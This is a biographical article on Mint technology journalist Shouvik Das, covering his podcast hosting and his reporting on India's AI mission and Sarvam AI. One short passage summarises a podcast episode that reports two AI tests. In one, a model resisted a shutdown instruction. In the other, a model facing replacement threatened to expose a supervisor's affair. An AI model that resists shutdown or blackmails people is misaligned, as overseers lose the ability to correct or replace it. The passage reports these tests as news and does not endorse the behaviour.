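# Shouvik Das: career and AI reporting at Mint

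## Career, posts at Mint and podcast hosting

Shouvik Das is an Indian technology journalist who has covered artificial intelligence, consumer electronics and technology policy for the business daily Mint. Since 2023 he has also hosted the paper's technology podcast, Mint Techcetra, for most of that time with the veteran technology journalist Leslie D'Monte.

Mint is an English-language newspaper for business readers. HT Media, the Delhi company that also publishes the general daily Hindustan Times, launched it in 2007 and runs its website, livemint.com. Mint's journalists make the podcast jointly with HT Smartcast, HT Media's podcast arm.

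### Posts at Mint

Das was at Mint by 28 July 2023, when the paper introduced "Mint's Shouvik Das" as the presenter of a podcast episode about a low-cost phone from the telecoms company Reliance Jio. Das may have joined some time earlier, but the public record does not establish when, or which newsrooms, if any, Das worked in before Mint.

Shouvik is a common given name among Bengalis and Das a common surname, so an old byline or author profile with a matching name is weak evidence on its own. The best way to identify the Mint reporter is by a LinkedIn account. Mint printed its address next to Das's name and job title in the podcast's description, and again in episode notes from November 2025. An earlier job can be attributed to Das only if something ties it to that account or to the Mint reporter.

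The same description is the main source for Das's titles. In the version on the podcast directory Podchaser on 27 May 2024, Mint listed Das as a special correspondent, a senior reporting grade at Indian newspapers. Mint also named Das, D'Monte and Deepti Ahuja of HT Smartcast as the weekly hosts. The three first presented an episode together in January 2024, so Mint probably wrote the description between then and late May, and Das probably held the title at some point in those months.

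By 13 December 2024 Mint had changed the entry to assistant editor, usually a more senior post. Das was probably promoted during 2024, but the date is uncertain because a publisher can take months to correct a podcast description, and directories can go on showing an old one for years. In an extreme case, the directory moon.fm listed episodes up to March 2026 below the old text in which Mint presented Prasid Banerjee, the show's host before Das, as its "resident tech-expert".

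Das kept reporting on AI after the new title, assistant editor, appeared. On 31 May 2025, Mint's Kolkata edition carried Das (2025), *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models*, on the government programme that subsidises computing for AI developers. On 18 June, the Mumbai edition carried another story on the programme, Das (2025), *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table*, for which Das drew on Mint's interviews with founders of three shortlisted startups.

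### Mint Techcetra before Das

The podcast began in 2019, four years before Das's first credited episode. Mint released 81 episodes in 2020, its most in any year, and the catalogue had reached 300 episodes, or roughly 100 hours of audio, by May 2026.

Banerjee was the regular newsroom voice in the early 2020s, and Mint credited Banerjee as host from January 2021 through 2022. Banerjee's episodes typically ran ten to fifteen minutes and either explained one piece of technology news or reviewed a new phone or pair of earphones. Banerjee also recorded longer interviews with executives from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Dell.

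Other presenters shared the feed. Much of the catalogue consists of interviews with company executives about their own products, some in series that carried an outside organisation's name. In 2023, for instance, Mint ran one series "brought to you by nasscom", the Indian technology industry's trade association, and another under the name of GE HealthCare, a maker of medical equipment. Presenters of such episodes included RJ Aayush, a radio host, and Ahuja, HT Smartcast's content head. Nelson John later presented a run of interviews with IBM executives. Mint's notes for January 2023 to March 2024 and January 2025 to March 2026 do not credit Das as host of any nasscom, GE HealthCare, Dell or IBM episode. The feed therefore contains a good deal of AI material, much of it promotional in tone, that has no visible connection with Das.

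### Das as host

Das replaced Banerjee as host in the summer of 2023, apparently without an announcement from Mint. Mint last credited Banerjee on 23 June, for a conversation with two guests about ChatGPT and generative AI. The next newsroom episode, on 20 July, has no named presenter. Mint first credited Das on 28 July, for episode 170, though Das could also have presented the 20 July episode.

For the rest of that year Das worked without a co-host. Mint credited Das on eight episodes between late July and the end of November 2023. Five were explainers of 11 to 13 minutes, close to Banerjee's format. In each, Das talked through the reasons for one development, such as the Indian price of a new iPhone. The other three were interviews of about half an hour with Muralikrishnan B, president of the phone maker Xiaomi's Indian business; Jaya Jagadish, who ran the chip designer AMD in India; and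 Jaspreet Bindra, a technology consultant. Three more newsroom episodes from August 2023 have no named host, so Das may have hosted more than eight.

The newsroom programme changed format on 12 January 2024, when D'Monte, then a senior associate editor at Mint, and Ahuja joined Das for a 47-minute discussion of that month's Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Ahuja was new to the programme but had presented company interviews on the same feed since at least September 2023. Earlier episodes had one reporter explaining one story, whereas the three now discussed several together. Mint advertised "personal anecdotes, sci-fi references, hearty laughter and buffoonery". The trio made seven episodes by 7 March 2024, all longer than half an hour. They sometimes brought in a guest, such as N.S. Nappinai, a senior advocate at India's Supreme Court, who joined them for International Women's Day.

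The group then shrank to Das and D'Monte, who presented Mint's *India’s smartphone dilemma and AI brings back the dead* around the time Indian mobile tariffs rose in mid-2024 and were the regular pair when 2025 began. Ahuja still presented occasional company interviews, including one in February 2025 with the Mercedes Formula One team's IT director. Between 20 January and 26 June 2025, Mint credited Das on eleven episodes, ten of them with D'Monte. The other was in May, after Das had travelled to Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, and attended a closed session that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held with journalists from several countries.

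### D'Monte's departure and the new season

On 8 August 2025 Mint announced that D'Monte was leaving the newspaper and the podcast. The farewell episode covered three decades in which D'Monte had moved from crime reporting to technology and worked at the trade publications Express Computer and Chip. For the next three months the feed carried only a few company interviews, hosted by other presenters.

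D'Monte returned after a short absence when a new season opened on 21 November 2025. Mint billed him as the host who "brings over his old tech friend Shouvik Das", whereas in June it had billed Das as the host and D'Monte as joining him. Their conversations otherwise continued much as before and mostly ran past 35 minutes. Mint credited Das on six episodes of the new season, the last on 16 February 2026. Two later episodes came from Nelson John's series of company interviews, and a third, on Indian IT firms, has no named host. In May 2026, the newest episode was still the one from 30 March.

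D'Monte returned to host a Mint podcast months after leaving Mint, so a hosting credit from that season does not show that the host was on the paper's staff. The show's description is also unreliable, because in August 2026 it still listed both Das, as assistant editor, and D'Monte as Mint employees, a full year after the farewell episode. Das may well have remained at the paper throughout, and there is no sign of a departure. But neither the February credit nor the old job title establishes that Das was still working there in late 2026.

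## How AI figures in Das's work since ChatGPT

By 2025 AI was a constant subject of Das's work at Mint. Das had bylines on stories about the Indian government's support for AI developers, and AI came up in all 17 podcast episodes that Mint credited to Das between January 2025 and February 2026. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT changed what Das covered, because there is no confirmed work by Das at Mint from before the chatbot's release. OpenAI released it in November 2022, eight months before the earliest credit that places Das at the paper.

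### Subjects from 2023 to 2025

Several of Das's podcast episodes in 2023 were about phones or chips, although Banerjee had already introduced generative AI as a topic on the programme. In a mid-2024 episode, Das and D'Monte covered both Indian smartphones and the use of AI to "bring back" the dead.

AI was prominent by December 2024, when three of the five episodes Mint released had AI or ChatGPT in their titles. One marked two years of ChatGPT and covered news about Bitcoin and the chipmaker Intel. Another was about Christmas gifts "with or without AI".

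The third, on 31 December 2024, was a 23-minute review of the year that covered AI and quick commerce (the delivery of groceries and other goods within minutes). Mint's review of 30 December 2025 ran for 38 minutes and was about AI throughout. Two episodes are too few to establish a trend, and Mint did not name the presenters in the 2024 title, although Das and D'Monte were the usual pair by then.

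Das's three confirmed newspaper stories on AI cover a much shorter period, from 31 May to 18 June 2025. All concern the IndiaAI Mission or companies it supports. A reporter on a daily paper would normally write many more stories in a year, so these three are examples of Das's reporting on chips, startups and government policy and cannot show how much of the beat AI took up.

### The GPU story of 31 May 2025

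The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of a little over ₹10,300 crore, or about $1.2 billion. Much of the programme concerns GPUs, which suit AI because they can carry out many calculations at once. The government approves private data-centre and cloud companies as GPU suppliers, then subsidises rentals for startups and researchers, bringing the price down to roughly ₹65 an hour.

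Das reported that on 30 May the government had approved another 15,640 GPUs and chosen three more startups to train AI models on the mission's chips free of charge. One was Gnani.ai, whose backers included the investment firm Info Edge Ventures. It planned to build a voice model that could process speech in real time and had 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Mint's subheading described such "sovereign" models as ones trained on a country's own data.

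The other two startups were Soket AI and Gan AI. Soket had the larger plan. ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development* described an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for defence, healthcare and education.

The opening of Das's story reports the government's decision and Gnani's plans without quoting anyone by name. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, had announced the decision at an event in New Delhi. ETV Bharat quoted him describing the chips as a "common compute layer" open to anyone from a doctoral student in a smaller city to a startup founder.

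Published figures for the number of new chips differ by less than two per cent. The German broadcaster DW gave 15,916, which brought the national total to 34,333. Digital India's official announcement, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), does not show which figure is right, because either would take the total past 34,000. Both round to the 16,000 in Mint's headline.

Das wrote that the government had approved the chips' "empanelment", which means adding them to a list of approved supply. Suppliers still had to install them before developers could use them. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, citing the Economic Times, reported that about 17,300 were in place by mid-June, roughly half of the 34,333 the government had approved. A third round of procurement was then under technical review.

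The programme continued to grow. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, published *Transforming India with AI*, which gave a headline figure of 38,000 GPUs. By December, the bureau reported, the government had received more than 500 proposals for foundation models and selected twelve developers. The twelve still included the three startups from the May announcement, Gnani, Soket and Gan AI, along with the large IT company Tech Mahindra and a consortium led by IIT Bombay. The list does not show whether Gnani had finished its voice model.

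The number of chips also doesn't indicate how good the resulting models will be. Singh reported in *India's AI compute race*, a 2026 article for the newspaper Business Standard, that the subsidy was lowering developers' costs. Industry experts told the paper that India would need much more than access to hardware to close the gap in AI capability.

### The Sarvam story of 17 June 2025

Das's next confirmed story was about Sarvam AI's use of that support. Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded the Bengaluru startup in 2023. On 26 April 2025, it became the first company to receive subsidised chips from the government to build Indian AI models.

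In May, Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters. Das (2025) reported in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps* that some people praised its support for ten Indian languages. Others complained that the company had built on a foundation model from the French company Mistral instead of making its own.

The distinction matters because the programme is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Training an existing model further on Indian languages costs far less than building one from scratch, but the result still depends on the original developer's work. However, Sarvam-M came out only weeks after the government's award, so it was weak evidence of what Sarvam would do with the subsidised chips.

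The story's new material was Sarvam's answer to its critics. Kumar told Mint at a gathering in Bengaluru that Sarvam was "not just a model builder" and wanted to focus on applications too. Kumar described the aim as a "full-stack" company, one that makes both the underlying models and the products people use. Das compared the plan to the approach of big technology companies, and reported that Sarvam's investors also considered the criticism unfair.

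Kumar said the government's money was "just incidental" and would not determine Sarvam's direction. As a founder, Kumar had a clear interest in presenting the company as independent. The terms of the support were still under discussion, and the headline of Das's story the next day raised the possibility of the government taking a place "at the table" in firms that received subsidised GPUs.

The plan also didn't specify how Sarvam would divide its effort between models and applications. Kumar said that models would give the company its basic capability, but that it was hard to quantify how much work went into each. Without some breakdown, outsiders would struggle to judge whether public support for model-building was mainly producing models.

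By early 2026 Sarvam was selling both. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government note dated 21 February, put the financial and computing support at ₹246.72 crore, or nearly $30 million at mid-2025 exchange rates. It lists three Sarvam models:

- Bulbul, which turns text into speech in 11 Indian languages
- Saaras, which transcribes speech in all 22 of the languages that India's constitution recognises
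- Vision, which reads documents, including handwriting and pages in mixed scripts.

The same note describes products for automated customer conversations, office work, video dubbing and AI that runs on a user's device. Sarvam was also developing voice services and fraud alerts for the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and planning computing centres with the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu.

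The list of products supports Kumar's claim that Sarvam would build applications as well as models, but it is less helpful on the objection about Mistral. The Press Information Bureau described Sarvam's platform as wholly Indian-developed but did not mention Sarvam-M, and none of the three models it listed is a general-purpose language model like the one that drew the criticism. The note is also government publicity for a company that the government funds, and its references include Sarvam's own website, so its performance figures, such as more than 100 million customer interactions, call for caution.

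### AI on the podcast in 2025

The podcast covered a wider range of AI subjects than the three newspaper stories, but it is a less certain guide to what Das thinks. Mint's episode descriptions are promotional summaries that seldom identify who said what, so an opinion in one could be Das's, D'Monte's or the summary writer's. The news stories don't show Das's views either, since the opinions in them belong to people such as Kumar.

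Das often covered India's place in the AI industry. On 28 January 2025, he and D'Monte discussed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that Donald Trump had announced a week earlier. Mint contrasted that sum with the $1.2 billion India had committed to its own AI mission over five years. The comparison is uneven because private companies were to finance Stargate, but it gives an idea of the difference in scale.

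Two weeks later the pair discussed India's annual budget and a visit by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mint's summary of that episode is the closest thing to a stated position from Das. According to the summary, the hosts welcomed government support for chips and foundation models but warned against trying to build everything from scratch. They compared AI with India's mobile-phone industry, which had struggled because the country lacked component suppliers, and favoured a mix of local work and partnerships with foreign companies. The episode came four months before Das reported the complaint that Sarvam had relied on Mistral. The summary attributes these views to both hosts and does not establish that Das held them when writing about Sarvam.

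Das and D'Monte devoted parts of two April episodes of the programme to ChatGPT's new image generator, which could imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. They discussed copyright, the effect on artists, and whether "ethical AI" was becoming a marketing label, as "green" had for some companies. In the second episode, they also discussed young people who confide in chatbots, and whether this was a form of therapy or a sign of loneliness.

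Das's solo episode on Google I/O, on 26 May, covered changes to Google's search engine, its Gemini 2.5 models and AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Mint's summary of the episode is favourable to Google and closely follows the company's own account, emphasising its long history in AI and the $13.5 billion it spent on research in a single quarter. The summary mentions no outside critics or competitors.

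A month later Das and D'Monte discussed layoffs at Microsoft and Google. They asked whether AI was really changing the work or giving companies an excuse to cut staff, and whether employers were doing enough to retrain people. The episode also covered the effect on Indian professionals in the United States and the low research budgets of Indian companies, including the IT firm TCS.

The episodes closest to AI safety, meaning keeping AI systems under human control, have no named host. Mint's description of the 3 June 2025 episode covers two tests of AI models. In one, by the research group Palisade Research, a model did not obey an instruction to shut down. In the other, an Anthropic model facing replacement threatened to reveal a supervisor's alleged affair. An episode on 9 June was about who is responsible when a companion chatbot causes harm. Das was one of the usual presenters at the time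 and may have taken part in both episodes, but Mint's descriptions do not confirm it.

### The season from November 2025

The first episodes of the new season gave AI a smaller part. On 21 November, Das and D'Monte mainly discussed a failure at the internet company Cloudflare, a leak of personal data about nearly 75 million people in India, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. They also briefly discussed India's approach to governing AI. They had first discussed the act in January, when their concerns included parental consent and the government's power to obtain data on national security grounds.

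The following week's episode was mainly about the transfer of an Indian rocket, the PSLV, to private manufacturers. Its AI item was about Google's image generator Nano Banana, which raised the risk of fake identity documents. The 19 December episode covered an Indian microprocessor, a folding Samsung phone and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. In its summary, Mint stressed how little most companies revealed about training data and risks.

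The review of 2025, published on 30 December, was the broadest discussion of AI governance. Mint said that rules and accountability had become as important that year as what AI could do. Companies had rushed to adopt generative AI and agents, then found that the systems invented facts or did not work with older software. Mint reported that India had avoided heavy regulation. The country was applying existing laws, watching competition and setting rules for labelling AI content, while investing in GPUs and models for Indian languages. Mint suggested that AI's success in India would depend less on chatbots than on automated phone lines, healthcare tools and public services for people outside the big cities.

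On 13 January 2026 the hosts discussed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had run into trouble under existing law in India, Malaysia and the European Union over its "Spicy Mode", a setting for sexual content. They debated whether the platform or the user should be responsible when AI output is obscene. Mint's description of the episode opened with an unattributed quotation that the matter was "not really a question of morality" but of respecting national laws. The rest of the episode was about gadgets from the Consumer Electronics Show, including Lenovo's 40-gram smart glasses.

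The 16 February episode covered amendments to India's IT Rules. According to Mint, these gave online platforms two hours to remove deepfakes and non-consensual imagery, and seven days to resolve users' grievances. Mint called the removal deadlines the strictest in the world. The hosts discussed whether platforms could meet the two-hour limit and whether the seven-day period would make them properly accountable. The episode's title refers to "unpalatable AI content", a much wider category than the deepfakes and non-consensual imagery in the description. Mint also did not specify whether the two hours run from a user's complaint or from an official order, which would greatly affect how practical the deadline is.

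The second half previewed the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that opened in New Delhi the same day. Mint described an Indian strategy of building small language models and applications for local languages instead of competing to produce trillion-parameter models. The models in Das's stories of the previous year were well below that size. Gnani had planned a model with 14 billion parameters, and Sarvam-M had 24 billion.
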